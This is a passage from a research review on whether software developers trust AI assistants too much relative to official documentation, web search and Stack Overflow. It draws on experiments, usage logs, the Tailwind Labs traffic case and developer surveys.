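The age of the models matters most for the car experiments, because a current assistant with web search might well look up the 4Runner's cargo space and get it right. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use trivia questions that two AI models had both answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves.

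Experiments in which the AI is wrong half the time exaggerate how many errors people would meet in everyday use, but not necessarily the share of those errors they would accept. That share could even be higher with a more accurate assistant, since people who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

Comparing cars is similar to looking up a software setting. Both questions have an exact answer, published by the maker, that is easy to confuse with a similar one, such as cargo space with the seats up or down, or `connectTimeout` and `connectionTimeout`. But the car searches often led straight to a useful comparison page, whereas a developer's search may lead to an outdated bug report. The 93% accuracy of search users is therefore probably too optimistic for some programming questions.

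The findings on public policy questions apply less well to developers. No reference page can settle whether higher taxes on the wealthy would raise revenue, and Republicans trusted the AI answers more than Democrats did. Developers might react differently to an AI label on an answer they can check.

Technical knowledge could help developers or make them overconfident. In the trivia experiment, people who were more familiar with terms such as "token" and "transformer" answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong, without doing significantly worse when it was right. Many developers would know these terms. But people who felt they knew the topic of a question were more likely to accept a wrong answer. A developer who has used version 2 of a library for years may run the same risk when asking about version 3.

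Developers also have more to lose from a mistake than the participants did, because they will have to repair the program. Participants in the car experiments received a fixed fee, and those in the trivia experiment received only an extra £0.10 per question. Participants also couldn't test answers the way developers can by running code, which quickly exposes an invented function but not an ignored timeout setting.

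## Experiments with programmers

The earliest experiments with programmers predate AI assistants and compare official documentation with what people find on the web.

### Official documentation, Stack Overflow and open search

In *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues had 54 people, most of them students, write code for Android apps. Depending on their group, participants could use only the official Android documentation, only Stack Overflow, only two books, or anything they liked. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks. Every task had both secure and insecure solutions, and the researchers made sure each source contained a secure one. In one task, an app had to connect to a server whose certificate gave the wrong name. One insecure solution was to accept any certificate, similar to setting `verify=False`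 in Python.

| Source available | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |

People with the documentation completed 40% of their tasks, compared with 67% for those with Stack Overflow. But the groups were almost the same size and each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure, so the Stack Overflow group's higher completion rate came entirely from insecure code. An app that accepts any certificate seems to work, so its flaw is harder to notice than the documentation group's failures.

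Participants who used the documentation or the books were more likely to call their source correct. That trust was well placed for security, but participants didn't always act on it. One said of a code example from Stack Overflow, "I know this is a very bad idea", and used it anyway.

Everyone in the free-choice group started with a Google search, and they opened more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow. Yet their results resembled those of the Stack Overflow group, perhaps because they often pasted in code from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Of the 41 relevant Stack Overflow threads that participants opened, 10 contained only insecure code examples, and just 3 of those 10 discussed the security implications.

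Students under time pressure may take more shortcuts than professionals do. However, the 14 participants who had worked as programmers produced slightly more working code than the others, and their code was no more secure.

A later experiment, reported in *Automatic API Usage Scenario Documentation from Technical Q&A Sites* (Uddin, Khomh and Roy, 2021), found no clear difference between documentation and Stack Overflow. Each of the 31 developers did four tasks with Java libraries that process structured data, using official documentation for one, Stack Overflow for another, any source including a search engine for a third, and the researchers' own tool, Opiner, for the fourth. Opiner collects code examples from Stack Overflow together with other developers' comments on them.

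Developers' solutions contained 46% of the expected functions and data types when they used Stack Overflow, about 50% with documentation, about 55% with everything, and 62% with Opiner. Only Opiner's lead over Stack Overflow was statistically significant. Developers took about 22 minutes per task with Stack Overflow and 24 with documentation, so there is little sign that either was faster. On one task, a single page of the documentation had all the information needed, and developers scored almost perfectly with both Stack Overflow and the documentation. The scores don't measure the code's security, so this experiment can't confirm or contradict the main finding of Acar and colleagues.

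### ChatGPT compared with Stack Overflow

Early studies compared AI assistants with Stack Overflow. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. The share was 45% for popular questions and 58% for rarely viewed ones.

Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, judged pairs of identically formatted answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. They could search Google, read documentation and run code, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers.

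Even so, participants rated the human answers as more correct, at 4.41 out of 5 on average compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT, and preferred them 65% of the time. The human answers probably were more accurate, so on average participants placed more trust in the more accurate answers. Distrust of AI may also have contributed to their ratings, since they could tell which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time.

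Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the experiment's eight questions, so about 63% of the preferred answers would have been wrong even if participants had chosen at random. The 77% figure still suggests that participants were poor at telling when ChatGPT was right, because people who could tell would have preferred its answers mainly on the three questions it got right.

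Seven participants gave ChatGPT's logical explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions as reasons for missing errors. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although familiarity with the topic made no significant difference. Participants often missed errors when checking would have required running code or reading long documentation, which fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking. ChatGPT's answers also included warnings about risks and side effects less often than human answers did.

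Kabir and colleagues give no comparable figure for errors in human answers. Their 39% therefore measures overreliance on ChatGPT but doesn't show whether the same people would have caught more errors in forum posts.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*, measured the quality of the finished code instead. They gave 23 students ChatGPT and 21 students Stack Overflow, and scored their work out of 100:

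| Type of task | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing an algorithm | 38.7 | 5.0 |
| Using a library | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| Debugging | 65.9 | 84.2 |

ChatGPT users were clearly faster than Stack Overflow users at writing algorithms, and the two groups took about the same time on the other tasks. Participants said that Stack Overflow had few posts relevant to the algorithm and library tasks, but was good at explaining specific error messages. The researchers matched the groups by questionnaire instead of assigning people at random, and only some of the students did each task. The scores measure how useful each source was, but not whether students believed it too readily.

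Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because ChatGPT could not search the web in either experiment and current models make far fewer mistakes about software.

### Confidence in insecure code

Security tasks allow a more direct test of overtrust, because researchers can ask programmers whether they think their code is secure and then check. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. This combination is the strongest sign of overtrust in any of these experiments.

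A newer experiment only partly supports this result. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), programmers worked on two tasks with or without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant: setting up encrypted connections in Java and setting up a login system based on OAuth, a standard for granting access to accounts. They knew the researchers would assess security, yet nobody in either group produced a fully secure solution. Most were still confident in their code. On the first task, one person with Copilot and three without it recognised that their solution was insecure. On the second, two people with Copilot and five without it did.

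Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these self-assessments, but so few people recognised the problem that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The group without Copilot was overconfident too, perhaps because a program that runs looks finished regardless of who wrote it.

An older test, cited in *Evaluating the Impact of ChatGPT on Exercises of a Software Security Course* (2023), compared a chatbot with internet search for fixing insecure code. The right fix was found by 3 of 15 people using the chatbot, which came from the software security organisation OWASP, and by 7 of 15 using search. A difference this small could be due to chance.

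*Google it or ask ChatGPT?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 developers wrote code using either ChatGPT or web search, including Google and simulated Stack Overflow queries. Those with ChatGPT shared more data. They may have trusted ChatGPT more to keep information private, but a chatbot also gives better help when it has the actual code, while a search engine needs only a few words. The study attributes disclosure to personal perceptions, external constraints and the features of the technology. Disclosure is a poor measure of trust in accuracy, because a developer may well paste confidential code into an assistant whose answers she doubts.

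### Learning an unfamiliar library

Trials from 2026 examine how using AI affects programmers' own knowledge, which they need to judge later answers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. All had web search and written instructions with short explanations of Trio. The researchers randomly gave half an assistant based on GPT-4o as well, and asked everyone to finish two tasks as quickly as possible. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

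The group with the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz and the other group about 65%, a difference of 4.15 points out of 27. (Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the second figure as 67% in its summary.) The largest gap was on debugging questions. Participants with the assistant took about 23 minutes on the tasks, compared with 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also encountered fewer errors, a median of one compared with three. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the other group learned by solving those errors.

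Participants seem to have noticed the difference. Those without the assistant rated their own learning higher, and some of those with it wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. So there is little sign that the assistant led people to overestimate how much they had learned.

How people used the assistant may matter a great deal. Seven participants asked it only about concepts, as they might consult documentation, and scored 65% on average. Four others had it write all the code and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but scored 39%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more capable or curious programmers.

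The trial provides little evidence about overtrust, because the assistant could write correct code for both tasks and accepting its code was usually safe. It bears on trust only indirectly, in that developers who accept correct answers without learning from them may be less able to spot a wrong one later. The low debugging scores make this plausible, but the quiz came straight after the tasks, so how long the gap lasts is unknown.

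In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested more directly how well people spot errors. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java program themselves and another with Qwen3-32B, a fairly small AI model. They could search the web for both. Once the programs passed the required tests, the researchers secretly planted errors and asked participants to find them. Participants also looked for errors in a program they had never seen.

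| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the AI model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People who worked with the model understood the code less well than if they had written it without the model, but better than if they had never seen it. The model also cut the average writing time from almost 25 minutes to less than 15. On programs this short, saving ten minutes easily outweighs half a minute of extra searching, but the missed errors could outweigh the time saved. The balance might also be different for larger programs, as several participants expected.

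Participants were only roughly aware of this difference in understanding. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 18 gave both programs the same score, 12 rated their own program higher, and 3 rated the other program higher. Higher ratings did go with finding errors faster.

Participants did not check the AI-written code more thoroughly to make up for having written less of it. In the screen recordings, 27 participants ran the supplied tests on the AI-written code and 25 ran them on their own code. Ten admitted that they had checked the AI-written code only superficially, and one said, "tests pass, zap, done".

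Coding agents could weaken understanding further, since they leave the programmer less to do. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot. The agent users did substantially worse on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. However, a smaller experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI.

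### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare an assistant, a search engine and official documentation at equal accuracy with professional developers. Uddin and colleagues included documentation and search but no assistant. Shen and Tamkin compared search alone with search plus an assistant. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a trial with three groups of 26 novices. One group had the official documentation of React, a library for building web pages, and could not use AI. The other two used AI, and one of them had to explain the AI's code. None of the groups represented ordinary search.

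Few experiments measure both belief and accuracy, and their results conflict. In one, participants rated human answers above ChatGPT's, which were less accurate. In another, from 2022, people with an assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in it. Findings of faster work and lower quiz scores can't resolve the conflict, because a developer can save time with an assistant, learn little from it, and still have a realistic view of how often it is wrong.

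A better experiment would give each source the same right answers and the same mistakes. Outdated information makes this possible without inventing anything, as in the timeout example:

| Source | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official documentation | Page for version 3, with `connectionTimeout` | Page for version 2, with `connectTimeout` |
| Search engine | Saved results led by a current forum thread | Saved results led by an outdated thread |
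| AI assistant | Answer recommending `connectionTimeout` | Answer recommending `connectTimeout` |

Each professional might answer 24 questions about libraries that are new to them, eight with each source. Two of the eight answers from each source would be wrong. The researchers would rotate the questions so that the right answer to each question appeared equally often with each source, as did the wrong answer. A correct page would always be one click away. The search results would contain no AI summary, since that would turn the search condition into a second assistant condition.

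Half of the wrong answers should make the code fail, and the other half should run without an error. Developers would rate how likely each answer was to be right after reading it and again after running the code. The researchers would record which pages the developers opened and test whether the final code worked and whether it had hidden faults. Paying developers for correct code would give them a reason to check.

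The comparison would need a fairly large sample. Suppose developers accept 50% of wrong answers from the assistant and 35% from search. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 170 wrong answers from each source, if they treat the answers as independent. If each developer saw two wrong answers from each source, the study would need about 85 developers. If only 5% of answers were wrong, which is closer to what people may expect of a good assistant, it would need about 425 developers.

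Enforcing a ban on AI would take some care. In the first pilot for the Trio trial, 35% of people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings.

If developers accepted more wrong answers from the assistant than from search, comparing how often they accepted right answers from each would show whether they were worse at judging the assistant's answers or more willing to accept them in general. In a second stage, the same developers could use the real products, and researchers could count the faults left in the finished code. Even if developers judge the assistant's answers poorly, their code may have fewer faults if the assistant is wrong less often.

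## Documentation traffic, usage logs and company cases

Website statistics, server logs and saved chats record what developers do in their ordinary work, without a researcher setting tasks or asking questions. They can show that developers have changed where they look for information, but rarely whether they trust a source too much, because the records seldom include whether the source's answers were right.

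### More Tailwind users, fewer documentation visits

Tailwind CSS is a free framework for styling web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, made its money from ready-made page designs and components, which it advertised in the framework's documentation. On 6 January 2026 it laid off three of its four engineers. The next day its co-founder, Adam Wathan, blamed "the brutal impact AI has had on our business" in a GitHub comment that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Wathan wrote that traffic to the documentation was "down about 40% from early 2023", although Tailwind was more popular than ever, and that revenue was down close to 80%.

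A developer's proposal to add llms.txt, a text file meant to help AI models find and read a site's documentation, to Tailwind CSS had been waiting since November 2025. Wathan declined it while answering complaints about the proposal. According to Gooding (2026), in *Tailwind CSS Announces 75% Layoffs as LLMs Reshape OSS Business Models*, he argued that making the documentation easier for models to read meant "less traffic to our docs" and therefore fewer people learning about the paid products, though he thought the file would be good for users.

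On his podcast, Wathan said Tailwind was about three times as popular as when documentation traffic was at its peak. If so, visits relative to use had fallen by about 80%. Developers asking an assistant instead of reading the documentation may not account for the whole drop. Popularity is usually measured by installations, and automated systems install a package again each time they build a program. AI tools also write Tailwind code by default, so some new users may never have meant to learn the framework. Other users have worked with it for years and know most of it by heart.

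Wathan described two effects of AI in *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, a Tighten podcast interview. People generate page designs with AI instead of buying them, and fewer people visit the documentation, where they would have discovered the paid products. The drop in documentation visits probably explains less than half of Tailwind Labs' lost revenue. Visits fell by 40%, but revenue fell by 80%, so revenue per visit fell by two-thirds. The drop in visits may explain more of the loss if the number of newcomers fell faster than total visits, because the company sells each customer one lifetime licence and so depends on new customers.

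Wathan named other causes of the decline in Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*. When revenue peaked in early 2023, developers were still discovering Tailwind or switching to it from other tools. By 2026 nearly all of them had heard of it, so there were fewer new customers. Free competitors had also appeared. He called AI a big part of the story but not necessarily all of it. The timing doesn't show how much of the decline AI caused, because revenue fell gradually, by roughly $15,000 a month. Wathan noticed the trend only when he plotted it at the end of 2025. He then calculated that the company had about six months before it could no longer pay its staff.

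The publicity brought in enough corporate sponsorship to cover the company's expenses. In September, Wathan (2026) announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that Shopify would support the framework, which by then had over 110 million installations a week. Tailwind Labs stopped selling its paid products to new customers.

The Tailwind case is good evidence that heavy use of a library no longer guarantees many visits to its documentation. But it is weak evidence that developers trust AI too much, because nobody measured how often AI-written Tailwind code was wrong. Styling mistakes also tend to be visible as soon as the page loads, so developers who let an assistant write the styling and then look at the result may be checking it sensibly.

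### Visits that analytics miss

A fall in page views can also mean that software is reading the page on a developer's behalf. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) tested how AI tools fetch documentation. He set up a small documentation site, logged every request to its server, and gave 15 tools the same instruction to get the documentation from its address. Nine were coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and six were assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He tested each tool three times in February and March 2026.

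Nine of the 15 tools made one request per prompt, four made two, Junie made three and Cline made four. Each tool behaved the same way in all three trials. None requested llms.txt, although the site had one. The file that Wathan declined might therefore have made little difference to his traffic unless developers pointed their tools to it.

Ordinary web analytics would miss most of these requests because it usually depends on a script that runs in the visitor's browser and reports clicks, scrolling and time on the page. Only two of the nine agents, Aider and OpenCode, used a full browser that runs such scripts. Most of the others just downloaded the page's text and code. Borysenko kept only server logs, so this conclusion is based on how the tools work, not on a comparison with analytics data.

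Server logs contain the requests from AI tools, but a site owner may not recognise them. Most of the coding agents sent only the name of the general-purpose software they used to fetch the page, such as `curl/8.4.0`, which many ordinary scripts also send. OpenCode's requests looked like those of a normal Chrome browser. The chat assistants were easier to spot, since most gave the name of the product or its maker.

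Suppose 1,000 people a month used to visit the page that lists the new names of the AWS settings. Now 600 people visit it, and agents fetch it 700 times. Analytics would show a 40% drop, even though total requests for the page had risen by 30%. Chen and colleagues found that some AI services reuse stored copies of pages, so one fetch can serve many developers, and even the server's count could be too low. Falling page views don't prove that documentation is unused. It may even still be the first source opened, but by an agent instead of a person.

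A fetch doesn't prove that the documentation was useful. Models sometimes receive the right page and write code that doesn't follow it. They can also answer without fetching anything, and Borysenko's test can't measure how often, because he gave every tool an address and told it to go there. Agents working on real programming tasks might open ten pages or none. The single address probably also explains part of the low number of requests, so Borysenko's view that agents compress a person's browsing into one or two requests needs testing on larger sites and more open-ended tasks.

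### The fall in Stack Overflow questions

The clearest sign that developers have changed their habits is the number of new questions on Stack Overflow. It peaked at 207,204 in March 2014 and was down to 1,442 in July 2026, a fall of 99.3%. Relevant Audience's *Stack Overflow logged 1,442 questions in July 2026* gives the figures, which come from the site's public database:

| Period | New questions |
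| --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each year fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022, so AI can't have started the decline. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* also notes that the volume peaked long before generative AI. One likely reason for the early decline is that the archive already answered many common questions. But the number then fell by 92% in three years, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* also describes a much steeper drop after ChatGPT's launch. AI seems the likely explanation for this steeper drop, since it is hard to think of another change large enough to cause it.

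Most people who use Stack Overflow have always read other people's answers without posting anything. PPC Land's *stack overflow drops to 1 442 questions in july* stresses that the count of new questions leaves out this reading, and that the site still holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. The figures therefore show that developers have almost stopped asking questions there, but not how many still reach old threads through Google or how many have moved from search to AI.

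They also do not show that developers trust AI more than people. A developer could reasonably prefer a chatbot for its speed while expecting it to be wrong more often.

The decline may still affect how well developers' trust in search matches its accuracy. With so few new threads, a search about a library released in 2026 will probably turn up fewer posts by people who have tried it, and older threads will be increasingly out of date. Developers who learned to rely on Stack Overflow when it was busy may now trust it too much for recent software, though nobody seems to have tested this.

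### From asking questions to giving instructions

Chat records show what developers want from an assistant. *Beyond Code Generation* (Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues, 2024), the earliest such study of professionals, collected the chats of 24 people in software jobs at ten European companies, who used ChatGPT at work for five days between March and July 2023. The study is now dated, but it covers the period when some professionals began asking a chatbot instead of searching. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and could not look anything up.

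Participants sought guidance on a work problem in 62% of 180 conversations about software engineering, asked for code or another finished product in 32%, and tried to learn a subject in 6%. They found the chatbot quicker than reading forums or long articles, especially for commands and API syntax. One typed "align text left blender python", as one would into a search engine.

About two-thirds of the participants in Khojah and colleagues' study reported high or moderate trust in ChatGPT's answers, and nobody trusted them completely. Those with low trust complained mainly about the lack of sources. Some of them kept using ChatGPT anyway and checked its answers, so they relied on it more than their trust ratings suggest. The study did not judge whether the answers were correct, so it is unclear whether the two-thirds trusted them too much or the rest too little. Given how often GPT-3.5 was wrong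 about software, high trust was probably a mistake for many questions.

Chats inside code editors look quite different. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor or GitHub Copilot in 11,579 sessions between September 2024 and March 2026. The developers used a tool that saves chats automatically and had published the files along with their code. An AI model sorted the messages by purpose, and one message could have several:

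| Purpose of the message | Share of messages |
| --- | --- |
| Write or change code | 34.5% |
| Report that something doesn't work | 24.0% |
| Ask for information or advice | 19.2% |
| Ask a general technical question (part of the 19.2%) | 3.6% |
| Have the assistant check code or its output | 4.0% |

General technical questions, the closest match to looking something up in documentation, came up only about once for every four sessions. Most other requests for information or advice were about the developer's own project. The developers may still have needed just as many facts about libraries. When someone tells an assistant to make a program give up on slow connections after five seconds, the assistant has to choose between `connectTimeout` and `connectionTimeout`. The developer never asks for the name of the setting and may not notice that there was anything to look up.

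When an AI tool answers with code, developers have to decide whether to trust the code. A developer who receives 200 lines has to work out which of the many names and defaults in them need checking, whereas one who asks for the name of a setting already knows which fact to check.

The messages suggest that developers notice failures they can see. Nearly a quarter reported a fault, often by describing a symptom or pasting an error log, and another 7.2% redirected the assistant when its code ran but did not do what they wanted. These developers were not accepting everything, but if they waited for something to break, they would miss an ignored timeout or an insecure default.

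Requests for checking were rare, and those in the table asked the assistant to check its own work or the developer's. Tang and colleagues warn that an assistant that diagnoses faults, explains the code and also validates it may become the only check on whether the code is right. However, the 4.0% doesn't measure how often developers checked answers, because the records don't show whether they opened the documentation, ran tests themselves or rejected a suggested change. Some clearly had documentation at hand, since in 8.5% of messages developers gave the assistant information, such as a file describing an API.

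The two studies can't show that developers moved from asking questions to giving instructions between 2023 and 2026. One counted conversations with a chatbot, and the other counted single messages in an editor, where developers would be expected to request code. The editor sample also consists largely of personal projects, two-thirds of them with a single contributor. Professionals working on a shared product may ask more questions and do more checking. The researchers also excluded sessions with command-line agents, in which developers hand over even more of the work.

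### When a false answer leaves a trace

Logs occasionally record people acting on a wrong AI answer. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes a case that the author's company, Soundslice, found by accident. Soundslice makes software for musicians that turns photographs of sheet music into music they can play back and edit. In its error logs, Holovaty began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature in plain text, a format the software had never supported.

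Holovaty was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself. He got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it. The company had been steadily getting new users who expected a feature that did not exist. Holovaty considered putting up a notice that ChatGPT was wrong, but the company decided to build the feature instead. He had mixed feelings about developing software "in response to misinformation".

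These users were musicians, so the case isn't direct evidence about programmers, but it does show people acting on a false answer outside an experiment. It can't be used to estimate an overreliance rate because nobody knows how many people received the same advice and ignored it or checked Soundslice's website first. An upload also doesn't prove that the user firmly believed the answer, since trying a feature is an easy way to find out whether it exists, much like running a line of code that contains an unfamiliar function.

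Something similar happened with Instant, a tool for programmers. Niki, a developer who works on it, writes in *Gaslight-driven development* that it used the command `tx.update` both to create records and to change them. AI models kept writing `tx.create`, which did not exist, so the company added it. He sees some sense in this because the models had suggested the name most developers would have guessed. He also thinks that developers who misuse an interface usually blame themselves, read the documentation and correct their code, so the maker may never hear about the problem. A log that contains only failures would miss these developers, who solved the problem by reading the documentation.

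## Surveys and interviews of developers

Researchers also question developers directly, because logs record where developers look for answers but not what they believe. In recent surveys and interviews, many developers say they turn to an AI assistant first when they need a fact, but most say they would not put AI-written code into a product without reviewing it.

### The 2026 Stack Overflow survey

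Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Asked where they look for answers, 83% of respondents said they search online and 70% said they ask an AI agent. People could choose several sources, so these figures don't show which one they try first. The two sources also overlap, since someone who searches with Google may read an AI summary first.

Stack Overflow reports that 72% of developers go to the people they work with for specific answers, 63% go to the code and 60% go to documentation.

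In the survey, 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to name their sources (52% very important, 27% important and 14% somewhat important). But participants in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues rarely used the chatbot's links. Of the survey respondents, 16% said they now visit Stack Overflow more often to check where an AI answer came from, while 64% said they visit less for simple questions.

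### Why 31% and 87% are not comparable

Stack Overflow announced that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". But it had changed the question and the possible answers.

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked how much developers trusted the accuracy of the output from AI tools. They could trust or distrust it, either "highly" or "somewhat", or choose a neutral answer. In 2026, Stack Overflow asked instead how far they trusted what AI tools or agents produced in their workflow, and it attached a condition to most of the answers:

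| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

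The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. Suppose a developer checks everything an assistant tells her because it is often wrong. In 2025 she might have answered that she somewhat distrusted its accuracy. In 2026 she could choose "when I can easily verify the output" and be counted in the 87% without having changed her mind.

Many people could have made that move. About 47% of respondents distrusted AI tools in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. If 31% trusted them, roughly 22% were neutral. The 2026 question offered no neutral answer and only one that expressed distrust.

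Stack Overflow could also have reported a fall in trust from 31% to 23% by counting only the 2026 respondents who said they trusted AI for many tasks, but that comparison would be just as misleading.

Trust may still have risen somewhat, since the models improved and developers used them more. But it would be odd for trust to nearly triple while developers' general opinion of AI tools hardly changed. In 2025, 59.7% viewed them favourably and 20.4% unfavourably, compared with 62.0% and 21.5% in 2026.

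Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust in AI's accuracy fell from 40% to 29%, though the company later gave the 2025 figure as 31%. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) compares the two years and notes that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option that "redistributed responses". Some people who had previously leaned towards trust may have chosen that option instead.

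The most useful result from 2026 is that 48% of surveyed developers trust AI output when they can easily verify it. This is sensible if they can tell which answers are easy to verify. For example, code can run even when it ignores a timeout setting, so a developer who only runs it may wrongly think the setting works.

### Asking the assistant first

Stack Overflow surveyed almost 900 users in February 2026, using questions designed with OpenAI. *Domain expertise still wanted* (Stack Overflow, 2026) reports that 36% of early-career and 39% of mid-career developers turn to AI first when learning something. Experienced developers were about equally likely to start with technical documentation (30%) or AI (29%). Overall, 58% of developers used both AI and documentation, and only 1% used AI alone.

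For *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. About half said they often or very often prioritised language models over other resources, such as documentation or discussions with peers. Here too, senior professionals did so noticeably less often than people at the start or middle of their careers.

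That question combined documentation with colleagues, so someone who still reads the documentation but no longer interrupts co-workers could have answered "very often". "About half" may also be too high because some participants seem to have chosen the upper end of every scale. On most of the ten questions about signs of addiction, including irritability when the tools were unavailable, more than half answered "often" or "very often", but their written comments rarely described such signs. Thirty-five of the 119 wrote that losing the tools would have little or no effect on their work, and one would "switch to Google and Stack Overflow".

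Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, followed professional software engineers for six months. They received 158 eligible responses in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, with 95 people taking part both times, so the data are now fairly old. In the first round, one participant wrote, "I now go to ChatGPT first, even before any search engine". By the second round, participants tended to describe this as routine rather than new. Vella and Blincoe didn't ask everyone to rate how they looked for information, so these comments can't show how many participants had changed their habits.

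Convenience is the usual explanation for consulting AI assistants before other sources. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Participants said they now gave lower priority to documentation, forums and senior colleagues because an assistant answers their exact question. One said, "I practically don't look at documentation anymore, unless it's something extremely specific". Twelve of the 13 had largely stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which syntax to use, and instead asked whether their solution fitted the project's conventions, business rules or architecture.

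*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found the same preference among professionals in Bangladesh when they faced unfamiliar technology. The study surveyed 137 people and interviewed 20 of them. Nineteen of the 20 said they tried to understand an unfamiliar task before handing it to AI. To do so, 15 asked AI for an explanation, while only 6 consulted documentation or other references.

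### Caution about code

The same people sound much more careful when asked about using the code. Most participants in de Souza Santos and colleagues' study said they would not be comfortable using AI-written code in production without human review, and a smaller group accepted it only for non-critical tasks. In Jahan and colleagues' survey, 89.8% said they often or always verified AI-generated code before using it, although 44.5% mostly or completely trusted it unmodified.

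Many of the junior developers in Brazil decided whether to use AI based less on deadlines or difficulty than on whether they could check the result. One said, "I don't trust anything I can't validate". They described a financial project in which a developer let AI implement a business rule that he didn't fully understand. The client noticed the error, and the team had to roll back operations.

Experience with the tools affects developers differently. Vella and Blincoe found that participants came to spend less of their time creating code and more reviewing, testing and debugging it. One participant said he had been more cautious six months earlier and had done "a lot more fact checking", while another was spending more time asking whether code was correct, secure or a hallucination.

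*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which 36% of respondents said they often trusted their AI tools more than themselves, and 47% disagreed. Heavier users tended to trust the tools more, but the relationship was weak. They were no less worried than light users about becoming too reliant on the tools.

### Overtrust or a sensible saving of time

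Developers may ask an assistant first even if they trust other sources more, because asking takes seconds and they can still open the documentation if the answer looks doubtful. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants "ended up going to docs" after an assistant kept suggesting obsolete methods, even when he had specified the version he was using. Another used AI chat for questions but would "always look for a corroborating answer elsewhere".

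De Souza Santos and colleagues treat frequent preference for a model over documentation as a sign of overreliance. A stricter definition counts only accepting a wrong answer as overreliance. The preference isn't a sign of that, because asking a model first saves time when the answer is correct, and the survey contains no information about whether the answers were right.

In the earlier example, where a check takes 3 minutes and an error wastes 60, skipping the documentation saves time overall only if fewer than 5% of answers are wrong. GPT-5.5's unaided scores were below 95 out of 100 even on library functions that had never changed. These scores aren't error rates for everyday questions, but they suggest that developers who ask an unaided model would lose time overall by skipping every check. Skipping makes more sense when a wrong answer fails within seconds of running the code, because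 the error then wastes far less than an hour.

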